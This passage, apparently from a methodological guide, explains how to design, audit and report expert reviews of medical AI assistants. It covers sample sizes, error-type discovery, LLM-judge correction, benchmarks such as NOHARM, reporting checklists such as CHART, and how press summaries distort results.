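Weighting can correct the mixture if the review includes enough queries of each kind. In the example, a hospital that knows its own mixture can average the 60% and the 40% equally and get the correct 50%. But weights can't replace queries that the sample excludes. Qiu shows this with programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a test had to come from a single project, only three projects had enough, and no weighting could recover the model's score on the other nine. The Real-POCQi review similarly lacks follow-up questions, so a hospital whose physicians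 mostly hold long conversations with an assistant would have to add them itself.

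## When is a small qualitative study sufficient?

A small qualitative study can be enough when a decision doesn't depend on a precise percentage. For example, a developer who reads 30 answers and finds that ten leave out a follow-up test already knows what to fix first. But a hundred queries are too few for many comparisons.

### Ratings and close reading

People call a study "qualitative" either because it relies on human judgement or because it produces descriptions rather than numbers. The NYU review relied on physicians' judgement, but its results were average scores, so the usual margins of error apply to them. In close reading, readers write down what is wrong with each answer, and the result is a list of error types with examples.

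The NYU physicians' optional comments were a limited form of qualitative feedback. A developer can learn more about what to fix from complaints about disorganised answers than from a low clarity score, but such comments can't replace the scores when comparing products.

### From notes to a list of errors

Close reading starts with open notes, because a fixed checklist at this stage would steer readers towards errors that were already expected. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues wrote free comments on 68 answers about their own papers. Their only hints were to look for wrong or irrelevant content and for missing content. They and a developer then attached short labels to the comments, which produced the 49 labels mentioned earlier.

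The next step is to group the labels. The team reduced the 49 labels to 20 error patterns in seven categories over three two-hour sessions. It dropped "misleading" because many different errors can mislead a reader. In the bariatric surgery example, "leaves out vitamin A" and "leaves out ferritin" would both become "omits a recommended test". "Doesn't ask which operation the patient had" would remain separate because the developer would have to fix it differently.

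A second reader then applies the list to the same answers without seeing the first reader's labels. If the two often disagree, either the definitions are unclear or one reader is missing errors, and they can find out which by discussing a few cases. One answer can have several errors, so readers should record all of them.

Finally, researchers need to test the list on new answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten other scientists to comment freely on 120 of them. Their comments covered all seven categories again and added some new subtypes, including invented equations and technical properties. The first 68 answers had therefore been enough to find the broad categories but not all the subtypes. The scientists in both rounds came from the same NASA research centre and the answers came from the same small model, so another assistant or field might need a different list.

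### When to stop reading

Qualitative researchers often stop at saturation, the point at which new material no longer adds new categories. Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson tested how soon this happens in a 2006 study of 60 interviews with women in two West African countries. They found few new themes after the first twelve interviews, and the main ones had appeared after six. But the women had similar backgrounds and answered similar questions. A hospital's queries to an AI assistant range from drug doses to rare diagnoses, so reviewing twelve answers would rarely be enough.

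In 2016 Kirsti Malterud and two colleagues proposed judging a sample by its "information power". They argued that a study needs fewer participants if its aim is narrow, the participants know a lot about the subject, the conversations are rich, an established theory guides the work, and the researchers want to understand a few cases in depth. Much of this also applies to studies of AI answers. Twenty answers about vitamin tests, with detailed notes from a bariatric specialist, may reveal more than 100 mixed answers with one-line comments. But information power doesn't give a number, so two teams can apply it to the same study and choose very different sample sizes.

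Saturation depends on how finely the readers divide the errors, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues' result shows. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose method that team followed, have objected to the idea of saturation because researchers create categories by interpreting their material, so there is no fixed set to exhaust. This objection is weaker for factual errors, such as a wrong dose, than for judgements such as "unhelpful tone".

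A run of answers without a new error type is also weak evidence that none remain. If a team stops after 20 such answers in a row, an error type that occurs in 5% of answers has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20.

The Good–Turing estimate, which estimates how much of a population a sample has missed, gives a better stopping rule. The expected number of new types in the next answer is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of answers read. If 100 answers contain five types that each appeared only once, about one in 20 further answers will reveal a new type. If every type has appeared several times, further reading will add little, at least for queries of the same kind.

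### Is 100 answers a good rule?

Developers often advise one another to read about 100 outputs before building an automated test. The earlier formula for the chance of finding no harmful answers works for any kind of error. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the chance that an error affecting a share p of answers occurs at least once in n answers:

chance of at least one example = 1 − (1 − p)^n

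| Share of answers with the error | 30 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A hundred answers will almost certainly include any error that affects one answer in ten, and will probably include one that affects 3%. A developer should fix these errors first, so reading a hundred answers is a sensible starting point. It is much less reliable for finding an error that affects one answer in a thousand.

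The table is also somewhat optimistic. A reader often needs to see an error twice to recognise a pattern. An error that affects 3% of answers appears at least twice in 100 answers about 80% of the time, and one that affects 1% does so only 26% of the time. The sample may also miss some kinds of error entirely. If an assistant has ten kinds, each affecting 3% of answers independently, 100 answers will miss at least one of them about 39% of the time.

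Readers must also notice the error. Only one of the ten scientists in the second round spotted invented citation details before seeing a checklist. If 3% of answers contain an invented citation and a reader notices one in ten of them, the reader has a 26% chance of finding any in 100 answers, compared with 95% if they noticed every one. Checking every citation in only 30 answers would give a 60% chance of finding one.

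The number of answers reviewed matters less if the first few have an obvious fault. If a third of answers stop mid-sentence, the developer should fix that and collect new ones, because reviewing the remaining answers would mostly reveal the same fault.

### Where a small study is enough

One verified example refutes a claim that something never happens. If a company says its assistant never invents sources, one invented source disproves this. A second expert should confirm that the source is invented, since the first could be mistaken, but they don't need to review more answers. The example does not show how often the error occurs.

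A small study can also explain a poor score. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models long data analyses with about 33 requests per task, and even the best model answered fewer than half of the requests correctly. When the researchers sorted the failures, 52% to 69% involved losing track of earlier steps or carrying an earlier mistake forward. A developer would need to read only a few dozen failures to see a pattern this common. Knowing the pattern would be useful because the models that took more steps were not consistently more accurate.

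Reading answers is also a good way to write a rubric, since the author needs to know which errors occur but not exactly how often. The teaching-chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues followed wrote its criteria with teaching experts, some of whom found this hard because they knew little about how language models work. Showing experts actual answers and asking what is wrong avoids part of that problem, because it draws on knowledge they already have.

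A small study can detect a large difference between two assistants in a narrow field. If one assistant would win 80% of untied comparisons on questions about bariatric surgery, a study with 20 such comparisons would detect its lead about four times in five. The result would apply only to bariatric surgery.

A small expert sample can reveal serious faults in an automated judge. If physicians reject 30 of 100 answers and the judge accepts 25 of those 30, the developer doesn't need a larger study to know that the judge is unsuitable for finding bad answers.

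### Where it is not enough

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which describes the NOHARM benchmark, argues that experts who review a sample of answers can't systematically find rare but severe failures. The detection formula supports this claim.

Close rankings are a problem for the same reasons as in a numerical review, and counting error types adds another problem. With 20 error types and two products, some types will be more common in one product by chance. A reader who looks for the largest difference will usually find one that seems important.

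A small study can also miss errors that are common within a subgroup. If only ten of the answers concern cardiology, an error that affects 10% of cardiology answers has a 35% chance of appearing in none of them.

A small study also cannot show that two assistants are equally good. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five LLM judges and seven criteria to compare two small models that coach dental hygiene students. One model scored higher in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but the differences did not meet the researchers' rule for separating the models on any criterion. They call the result a lean towards that model and warn that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence.

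### A hospital chooses between two assistants

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two assistants, A and B, for its physicians. It draws 140 queries at random from its own records, removes patients' details and puts every query to both products. It should collect the answers in the way its physicians will use the product. When Wu and colleagues typed some NOHARM cases into clinical products by hand, every product they could also test through an API did worse by hand, although they ran the two tests at different times.

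Two physicians first read the answers to 40 of the queries, without knowing which product wrote each one, and write open notes. They group the notes into eight error types. The most common serious one is omitting a test or follow-up appointment that the patient needs, so they choose it as the main comparison before reading any other answers. Then they count errors of each type in the answers to the other 100 queries. They use new answers for the count because a type that caught their attention in the first 40 may have been unusually common there by chance.

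Suppose product A omits something important in 22 answers and product B in 9. Both do so on the same 5 queries, only A does on 17, and only B does on 4. An exact test on the 21 queries where the products differ gives a p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. B cites a source that doesn't support its advice in 6 answers and A in 1, with no queries in common. This difference has a p-value of 0.125 and could easily be due to chance.

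The hospital can reasonably choose B if its physicians will check the advice and it can cancel the contract. It also knows to warn them that B's citations need checking. If the physicians had found 12 omissions from A and 10 from B, price or privacy would have been a better basis for the choice than the review. At four minutes per answer, the two physicians would need about 37 hours between them to each review all 280 answers.

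The same evidence would not justify letting patients use B without supervision. Even if neither product gave a dangerous answer in the test, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The hospital would need a much larger test and a way to find dangerous answers after launch.

### Experts who check a judge's grades

Small expert studies become more useful when a larger automated evaluation builds on them. In the simplest combined design, an LLM judge grades every answer and experts check a sample of its grades.

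*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about the rules for shipping dangerous goods, such as which chemicals a crew must keep apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 90 free-text answers, 30 from each model, and scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which produced 450 records. Two of the company's experts then reviewed 100 of those records and rated how far they agreed with the judge's score.

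One expert accepted 74% of the scores (95% confidence interval 65% to 82%) and the other 71% (61% to 79%). Their ratings of the scores agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. When they classified the judge's explanations as precise, plausible or incorrect, their kappa was only 0.12, so they probably interpreted those labels differently.

The audit gives only moderate support to Thomas and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is reliable. Each expert endorsed fewer than three quarters of the scores. The experts also saw each score before they judged it, which may have pulled their opinions towards it. The audit covered scores from 1 to 5, but the benchmark uses the judge to mark answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

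The judge and the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both come from Google. With about 33 records per model, the audit could have missed a moderate bias in Gemini's favour, and Thomas and colleagues say they did not test for one. Gemini also came first on multiple-choice questions, which a program scored against an answer key, and this is separate evidence that its lead is real.

DeShong and colleagues propose a better audit, in which experts grade the answers independently, without seeing the judge's grades. They consider a judge acceptable if it agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. They had not yet carried out this audit, so their own judges remain unvalidated. Their earlier checks, such as looking for missing scores and cut-off answers, can eliminate poor judges without taking up experts' time.

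Xu and colleagues used a blind audit for *LongDS-Bench*. Their judge and the human reviewers agreed on 93% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.86. However, the judge had a reference answer for every request, which made its task easier than grading open advice.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An audit shows how far the judge and the experts differ, and researchers can use that difference to correct the judge's results. In prediction-powered inference, experts grade a small random sample, the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one, and the estimate is

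corrected score = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the small sample

Suppose the automated judge accepts 72% of 2,000 answers. On another 100 answers that experts also grade, the judge accepts 74 and the experts accept 66, so the judge is too lenient by 8 percentage points. The corrected score is 72 − 8 = 64%. If the judge wrongly accepted 11 of the 100 answers and wrongly rejected 3, the margin of error is about 7.4 points. It would be 9.3 points with the 100 expert grades alone. The 2,000 automated grades thus add as much precision as about 56 more expert grades.

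A refined version of the method gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative. Even so, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that there is a limit to what the judge can add. For yes-or-no grades and a random sample, no unbiased correction can multiply the value of the expert grades by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades. An unlimited number of automated grades would not raise this ceiling. The researchers also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the assistant gives an acceptable answer. The judge can then at most double the value of the expert sample, or equivalently halve the number of expert grades needed.

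In the table, the judge agrees with the experts on 86 of 100 answers for each of the two assistants.

| | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert both accept | 63 | 81 |
| Only the judge accepts | 11 | 5 |
| Only the expert accepts | 3 | 9 |
| Both reject | 23 | 5 |
| ρ² | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Most that the judge can add to 100 expert grades | 87 | 14 |

The judge rejects 26 of the weaker assistant's answers and is right about 23 of them. It rejects 14 of the stronger assistant's answers and is right about only 5, so most of the failures it reports for that assistant are its own mistakes. The same judge therefore becomes less useful as the assistant improves.

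In tests with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the largest possible saving was usually less than a factor of two, often much less. The main exception was when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Those models are now outdated, but the proof applies to any judge, including a poorly instructed person. The limit rises when checking an answer is easier than writing one. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit is four instead of two.

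The correction is worth making even when it barely reduces the number of expert grades needed, because uncorrected scores can produce false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests directly on judges' scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has too little random error to mask a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference between systems.

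Arawjo's software does not make a correction with fewer than 15 expert grades. He considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2. By that rule, the judge in the table is worth using for the weaker assistant but not for the stronger one.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects a judge in another way, by building its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers into the estimate. In the first example, the judge accepts 63 of the 66 good answers and 11 of the 34 bad ones. A judge with these error rates would accept 72% of answers if about 63% were good, so a simple calculation with these rates gives almost the same result as before.

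Most of these methods require experts to grade a random sample. If they grade only the answers the judge found doubtful, the measured bias won't apply to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for rankings, so researchers can use earlier results to choose which pair of models to compare next.

Even with these corrections, a judge can help find rare dangerous answers but can't show that few remain. Suppose it flags 40 of 10,000 answers as dangerous and physicians confirm 15. The hospital has found 15 dangerous answers that a review of 100 would almost certainly have missed. But if physicians also read 300 random unflagged answers and find nothing dangerous, up to 1% of the unflagged answers, or about 100, could still be dangerous.

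### Reusing expert judgement

In most expert reviews, physicians rate answers, and their ratings are of little use when the product changes. In NOHARM, physicians rated possible medical decisions instead, so the same ratings can be reused for every later product.

Wu and colleagues selected and reworked 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 real requests for advice that physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. Eight language models proposed both sensible and harmful actions a physician might take in each case, and the researchers merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249. Three physicians independently rated every action, giving 12,747 ratings. The scale ran from 1, for actions that could cause severe harm if taken, to 9, for actions that could cause severe harm if omitted.

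A language model matches the recommendations in an assistant's answer to the list. On 1,410 verdicts, this grader's average kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. The researchers could therefore test 45 language models and four clinical tools without asking physicians to rate each new answer. They found that more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook in ordinary reading.

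The design also compares the models with an assistant that recommends nothing. Such an assistant would make a severe error in 37% of cases, while the worst model did so in 24.6%. Without this baseline, a reader might conclude from the 24.6% that physicians would be safer without any advice.

NOHARM still has only 100 underlying cases. Each has ten variants with changed details, but these test whether an assistant's advice stays stable, not whether it can handle other illnesses. Physicians chose the cases for their detail and clinical importance, so the error rates don't apply directly to a hospital's everyday queries. The grader often marks advice as missing when an answer only implies it. It can also score only what is on the list, so an unusual harmful recommendation that none of the eight models made could go unscored.

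### What happens when people use the answers

The methods described so far assess only the text of an answer. They can't measure what users ask, what they read or what they do afterwards, which can matter more.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

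Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition. A physician who reviewed only the models' direct answers would have had no reason to expect the participants' results.

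Two other common tests also did not predict how well participants did. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to participants' results. Simulated users did better than the real participants, and their results varied less.

A small qualitative study inside the trial helped explain the failure. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 users supplied more later. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%, but the problem is clearly common. The researchers also found that when two users described a possible brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

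Participants also often failed to name relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one afterwards. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants had trouble telling which.

These models are now outdated, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. In a more recent randomised study by the NOHARM team, 101 physicians wrote plans for real cases with or without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made, and they still scored below the leading models alone. Physicians may have benefited where the public did not because they knew more medicine or because their model was better,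 but we can't tell which from these two studies. To find out whether an assistant improves care, a hospital would have to give it to some physicians and not others, and compare what the two groups decide for their patients.

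## How should an expert review be reported?

A win difference or an average score is of little use to readers unless they know how the researchers obtained it. A hospital has to judge whether the result applies to its own physicians' questions, and another research team needs enough detail to repeat the review.

### What readers need to know

A report should explain where the queries came from, how the researchers chose them, which ones they excluded and whether they changed the wording. Feng and colleagues, for example, printed the full prompt they gave a model to reword the Real-POCQi queries. They told the model to change only very minor details and to add nothing about the patient. Readers can judge from the prompt whether the rewording might have made the queries easier.

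Products change without notice, so readers also need the exact version of each system and the day it answered. The NYU team named the 11 December 2025 release of GPT-5.2 but gave only the month it collected the answers. OpenEvidence has no version numbers, so the date is the only way to identify what the physicians judged. The report should include the full prompt, the access route and settings such as web search for the same reason.

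A report should give the number of reviewers, their qualifications, how many people the organisers invited, and how much the reviewers were paid. Feng and colleagues disclose that OpenEvidence paid the physicians, but not how much or on what basis. A flat fee rewards speed more than an hourly rate does, so knowing the basis of payment would help readers interpret the median of 127 seconds per comparison.

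The exact wording of the rating form can matter as much as the names of the criteria. The peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* quotes parts of the NYU form. Answers earned the top clarity score if they were "exceptionally clear and skimmable", and the top safety score if they were "proactively safe", with warning signs, contraindications and advice on when to escalate. A correct one-line answer to a simple question might miss the top safety score because it contains no warnings. This wording probably favours assistants that add headings and warnings without being asked.

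Researchers should also define who counts as having finished. Feng and colleagues write that 149 physicians completed the full evaluation, but their table gives an average completion rate of 58.1% for the real queries. The number who submitted at least one rating is also 149, so "completed" seems to include people who stopped partway.

Counts are more informative than test results alone. The NYU team reported a non-significant test for harmful content and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.86 for the harm flag, which corresponds to 93% raw agreement. If the team calculated kappa from pairs of physicians, the physicians must have split on roughly 60 of the 600 answers, with one or two of the three flagging harm. A safety team would want to read those answers regardless of the test result.

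Finally, a report should state who funded the study, what the funder controlled and which analyses the researchers fixed in advance. A dated public registration lets readers check that the plan came first. Feng and colleagues don't mention one, so readers largely have to trust them about when they made their plan.

### What the guidelines cover

Several groups have turned requirements like these into checklists. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies of chatbots that give health advice. In two rounds of voting, 531 people from medicine, research, publishing and patient groups rated possible items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list. According to the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, six journals published CHART at the same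 time.

TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in the same year, covers a wider range of medical studies that use language models. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents QUEST, a framework for planning and running such evaluations. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, 2022), from computational linguistics, is a long questionnaire that researchers fill in about any human evaluation of computer-written text.

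| | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM | QUEST | Human Evaluation Datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | State whether reviewers knew which chatbot they were judging | No separate item | Blind the reviewers and describe how | No separate question, but one on what reviewers see |
| Reviewers | Number and characteristics | Qualifications, instructions and demographics | People who represent the intended users | Number, expertise, recruitment, training and whether paid |
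| Agreement | No separate item | Report it | Measure it | Report it |
| Sample size | Explain how the researchers chose it | Describe the test data | Prefer larger samples, within practical limits | Number of outputs and statistical power |

CHART has the strictest requirements for reporting on the chatbot itself. Researchers must report the full date of the queries, the city and country where they were made, the prompts, and every answer in full. They must also state whether each prompt was entered in a separate chat, since earlier messages can affect later answers.

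CHART is weaker on the reviewers, with no item on their pay, how far they agreed or whether the blinding worked. It also sets no minimum sample size, so a team could comply by reporting that it stopped at 20 questions because it ran out of time. A team that used CHART for the chatbots and the datasheet for the reviewers would cover most of these gaps but would still have to add a check of the blinding.

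A complete report can still describe a biased study, and Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents one. An assessor rates nine possible sources of bias as low, high or unclear risk, including whether the questions match the intended use and whether the researchers fixed their outcomes in advance. For blinding, the assessor also looks for evidence that it worked. If information is missing, the rating is "unclear". That would be reasonable for the blinding in the Real-POCQi review, because Feng and colleagues did not report checking whether it worked.

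In a pilot with 16 studies, pairs of assessors agreed on 86.1% of ratings (kappa 0.70). They agreed much less on whether researchers had selected the AI's answers fairly (kappa 0.30). Ye and colleagues later moved the pilot version's section on conflicts of interest to a list of additional considerations, reasoning that a commercial interest can cause bias but is not itself a bias. A sponsored study could therefore get nine "low" ratings, so readers should check the funding separately.

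*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* compared 27 reporting checklists for AI in healthcare and found that some had been developed much more rigorously than others.

### How practice measures up

Reporting was poor before these guidelines appeared. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies in which people had rated language models' answers in healthcare. In 41 (29%), the researchers wrote that the evaluators were blinded, in 20 (14%) they wrote that the evaluators were not, and in 80 (56%) they gave no information about blinding. Most studies used 100 answers or fewer and 20 evaluators or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where mistakes can be especially serious, had a median of two evaluators and 22 answers.

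Other details are often missing too. In an earlier review of 137 chatbot studies, Huo and colleagues found that fewer than 40% gave key facts about the queries, such as their date or the number of prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney disease. Most explained their background and aims well, but many did not report how they prompted the model, and few shared their code.

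The main overview of OpenEvidence is a 2026 systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Its search, which ran to January 2026, found only eleven studies, many of them small or limited to one specialty. OpenEvidence performed best on structured questions that guidelines answer and less consistently on complex cases. Because the company keeps updating the product, the review warns against comparing results from different dates.

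The review's risk-of-bias table lists the blinding of raters as unreported or unspecified in seven of the eleven studies. A second table lists blinded or anonymised ratings in six, so the tables contradict each other about at least two studies. For example, the first table lists blinding as unreported for a study in which surgeons rated the answers, but according to the second, the surgeons saw anonymised answers.

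Neither table shows that a lack of blinding biased a result, since "unclear" means only that the reviewers couldn't tell whether a study was blinded. But a reader who wants to know has to go back to the original papers. One explicit sentence in each paper might have prevented the confusion.

Some newer studies do use the guidelines. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which tested five chatbots on 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain, includes a completed CHART checklist. In another completed checklist, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the researchers marked the item on reference answers as not applicable and gave the pages that explain why. Readers can see at once that the evaluators had no agreed answer to compare against. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that earlier medical guidelines improved reporting, but it is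 too soon to know whether CHART has.

### What the two June reviews disclosed

The first version of the NYU study lacked much of what another team would need to repeat it. A referee listed as missing the exact prompts, the sampling procedure, the models' settings, any limits on length and the reliability of the automated scoring. The team added most of these, along with a table of prices. It also acknowledged that it had not compared the systems' speed or the quality of their citations.

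The NYU team released its code and rubric but withheld its 100 queries for privacy reasons. Spichak reports that it published only sample questions. Feng and colleagues released their questions, the systems' answers, the physicians' ratings and the analysis code.

A critic who suspects that physicians misjudged OpenEvidence's answers in the Real-POCQi review can read those answers and ask other physicians to rate them, but a critic with the same suspicion about the NYU review can examine only the form and the method, not the full evidence. Except for how OpenEvidence selected the queries, the Real-POCQi review is therefore easier to check, though that doesn't make its result more likely to be right.

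### Privacy, contamination and replication

Publishing a hospital's queries lets others repeat the review, but it may expose patients' private information. The queries also can no longer serve as a secret test. If a model released in 2027 does well on the 620 Real-POCQi questions, nobody outside its developer will know whether it was trained on them.

Protecting privacy can also change the test. Feng and colleagues left out queries that might identify a patient, which may have removed some of the most detailed cases. Their physicians judged answers to reworded questions rather than to the questions as physicians had typed them. Ye and colleagues warn that correcting users' spelling or splitting up their questions can make an assistant seem better than it is in practice.

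Keeping the queries private avoids some of these problems, but only for a time. To run its review, the NYU team had to send its queries to products from five companies. The terms of each service determine whether the company may keep the queries or train on them, so a second test with the same queries would be less secure.

Hospitals can share some information about the queries without releasing them all. They can publish half and keep the rest for a later test, although a smaller test is less precise. Around a 50% rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 queries, compared with 10 with 100. Hospitals can also let outside researchers read the queries under a confidentiality agreement, as they already do with patient records. Or they can publish every rating with the query's specialty and length but not its text, so that others can at least repeat the statistics.

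A team that keeps its queries private can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the team later shares the file with an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that the queries haven't changed since the team published it, but not that the team chose them fairly.

### How results change in the retelling

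Most people learn about a review from a summary, where small errors can change the review's meaning. *General-Purpose LLMs Outperform Specialised Clinical AI Tools, Nature Medicine Study Finds*, posted the day after the NYU review appeared, describes a blind evaluation with 12 physicians and 1,800 real clinical queries, but the review had 100 queries and 1,800 sets of ratings. The error makes the evidence seem much stronger than it is. If an assistant gave no harmful answers to 1,800 queries, the upper limit on its rate of harm would be about 0.17%, compared with 3% for 100 queries.

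The same summary presents Gemini's 97.4% and GPT's 94.2% as results of the blind evaluation, but they are scores on multiple-choice exam questions. It also gives the clinical tools' scores as around 80%. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the correct figures, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The error makes Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence appear to be about 17 percentage points instead of about 8.

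The summary then attributes the clinical tools' poor performance to irrelevant search results, and UpToDate's refusals to overly strict safety filters. The NYU team had told its referees that it was hard to know why the tools did worse, because their design is secret.

eMarketer keeps the three tests apart and reports exact scores for each. Even so, its headline refers to "physician tests", although physicians rated the answers in only one of the three, and language models did the scoring in the other two.

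In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* (2026), the oncologist Ido Wolf gives the number of real queries correctly but writes that "General models won on all parameters". The physicians did give the general models higher average ratings, but they also flagged harmful and invented content, and the systems did not differ significantly on those flags. The column would therefore mislead a reader worried about safety. The headline names ChatGPT as the winner, although Gemini came first in the examination and with the physicians. The column appeared in November, more than four months after the Real-POCQi review, but doesn't mention that review's opposite result.

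Researchers can make such errors less likely, though they can't prevent them all. An abstract could state in one sentence that 12 physicians rated six systems' answers to 100 queries, with three ratings per answer. The next sentence could give the scores, and the one after that could say that there was no difference in harm flags. A journalist would then be less likely to miss either result.

### A model paragraph

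The following paragraph reports an invented review of two invented assistants. The numbers in brackets mark its sentences.

> *This example is invented.* (1) Internists at one hospital typed 8,200 queries into its assistant in September 2026. Researchers removed follow-up questions and anything that could identify a patient, then drew 100 of the remaining 6,900 at random. (2) On 12 October they sent each query once, unchanged and without added instructions, to Assistant A (version 4.1) and Assistant B (no version number) through the companies' APIs, with web search on. (3) They emailed 240 internists at other hospitals, and 12 took part for $120 an hour. Four of the 12 used Assistant A at work and three used Assistant B. (4) For each query, three internists independently compared the two answers, in random order and without product names or citations, and chose the more useful one for patient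 care or "about equal". (5) Afterwards, the internists guessed the source of 60 answers from each product. They were right about 21 of Assistant A's answers and wrong about 18, right about 19 of Assistant B's and wrong about 17, and didn't know for the rest. (6) At least two internists preferred Assistant A on 47 queries and Assistant B on 27, a win difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 36). Pairs of internists made the same choice 58% of the time (kappa 0.36). (7) At least one internist flagged possible harm in 4 of Assistant A's answers and 3 of Assistant B's, too few to compare their safety. (8) The researchers excluded 6 of the 300 comparisons because they took less than ten seconds; including them gave a win difference of 19 points. (9) They had publicly registered the win difference as the main result on 1 October, but harm flags were not in the plan. (10)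 The hospital paid for the review, and neither company saw the results before publication. (11) The rating form, ratings and code are public, and outside researchers can read the queries after signing a privacy agreement.

| Sentence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| 1. Queries | Whether the questions resemble those at the reader's own hospital, and how many the researchers removed before sampling |
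| 2. Systems | Whether either product has changed since 12 October, and whether both had the same access to the web |
| 3. Reviewers | That only 5% of those invited took part, and that neither product had many more users among them |
| 4. Rating | That the result is about usefulness, so it can't support a claim about accuracy or citations |
| 5. Blinding | That the Bang index is 0.05 for Assistant A and 0.03 for Assistant B, so few internists recognised the products |
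| 6. Main result | The confidence interval, which anyone can recalculate from the counts, and the 26 queries on which neither product had a majority |
| 7. Harm | That Assistant A's true rate of flagged answers could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 8. Exclusions | That the excluded comparisons did not decide the winner |
| 9. Plan | That the researchers chose the main result before they had any answers, and that the count of harm flags came later |
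| 10. Funding | Who could have influenced the design, and whether the hospital had a reason to prefer one product |
| 11. Data | The calculations, from the public ratings, and the choice of queries, by applying for access |
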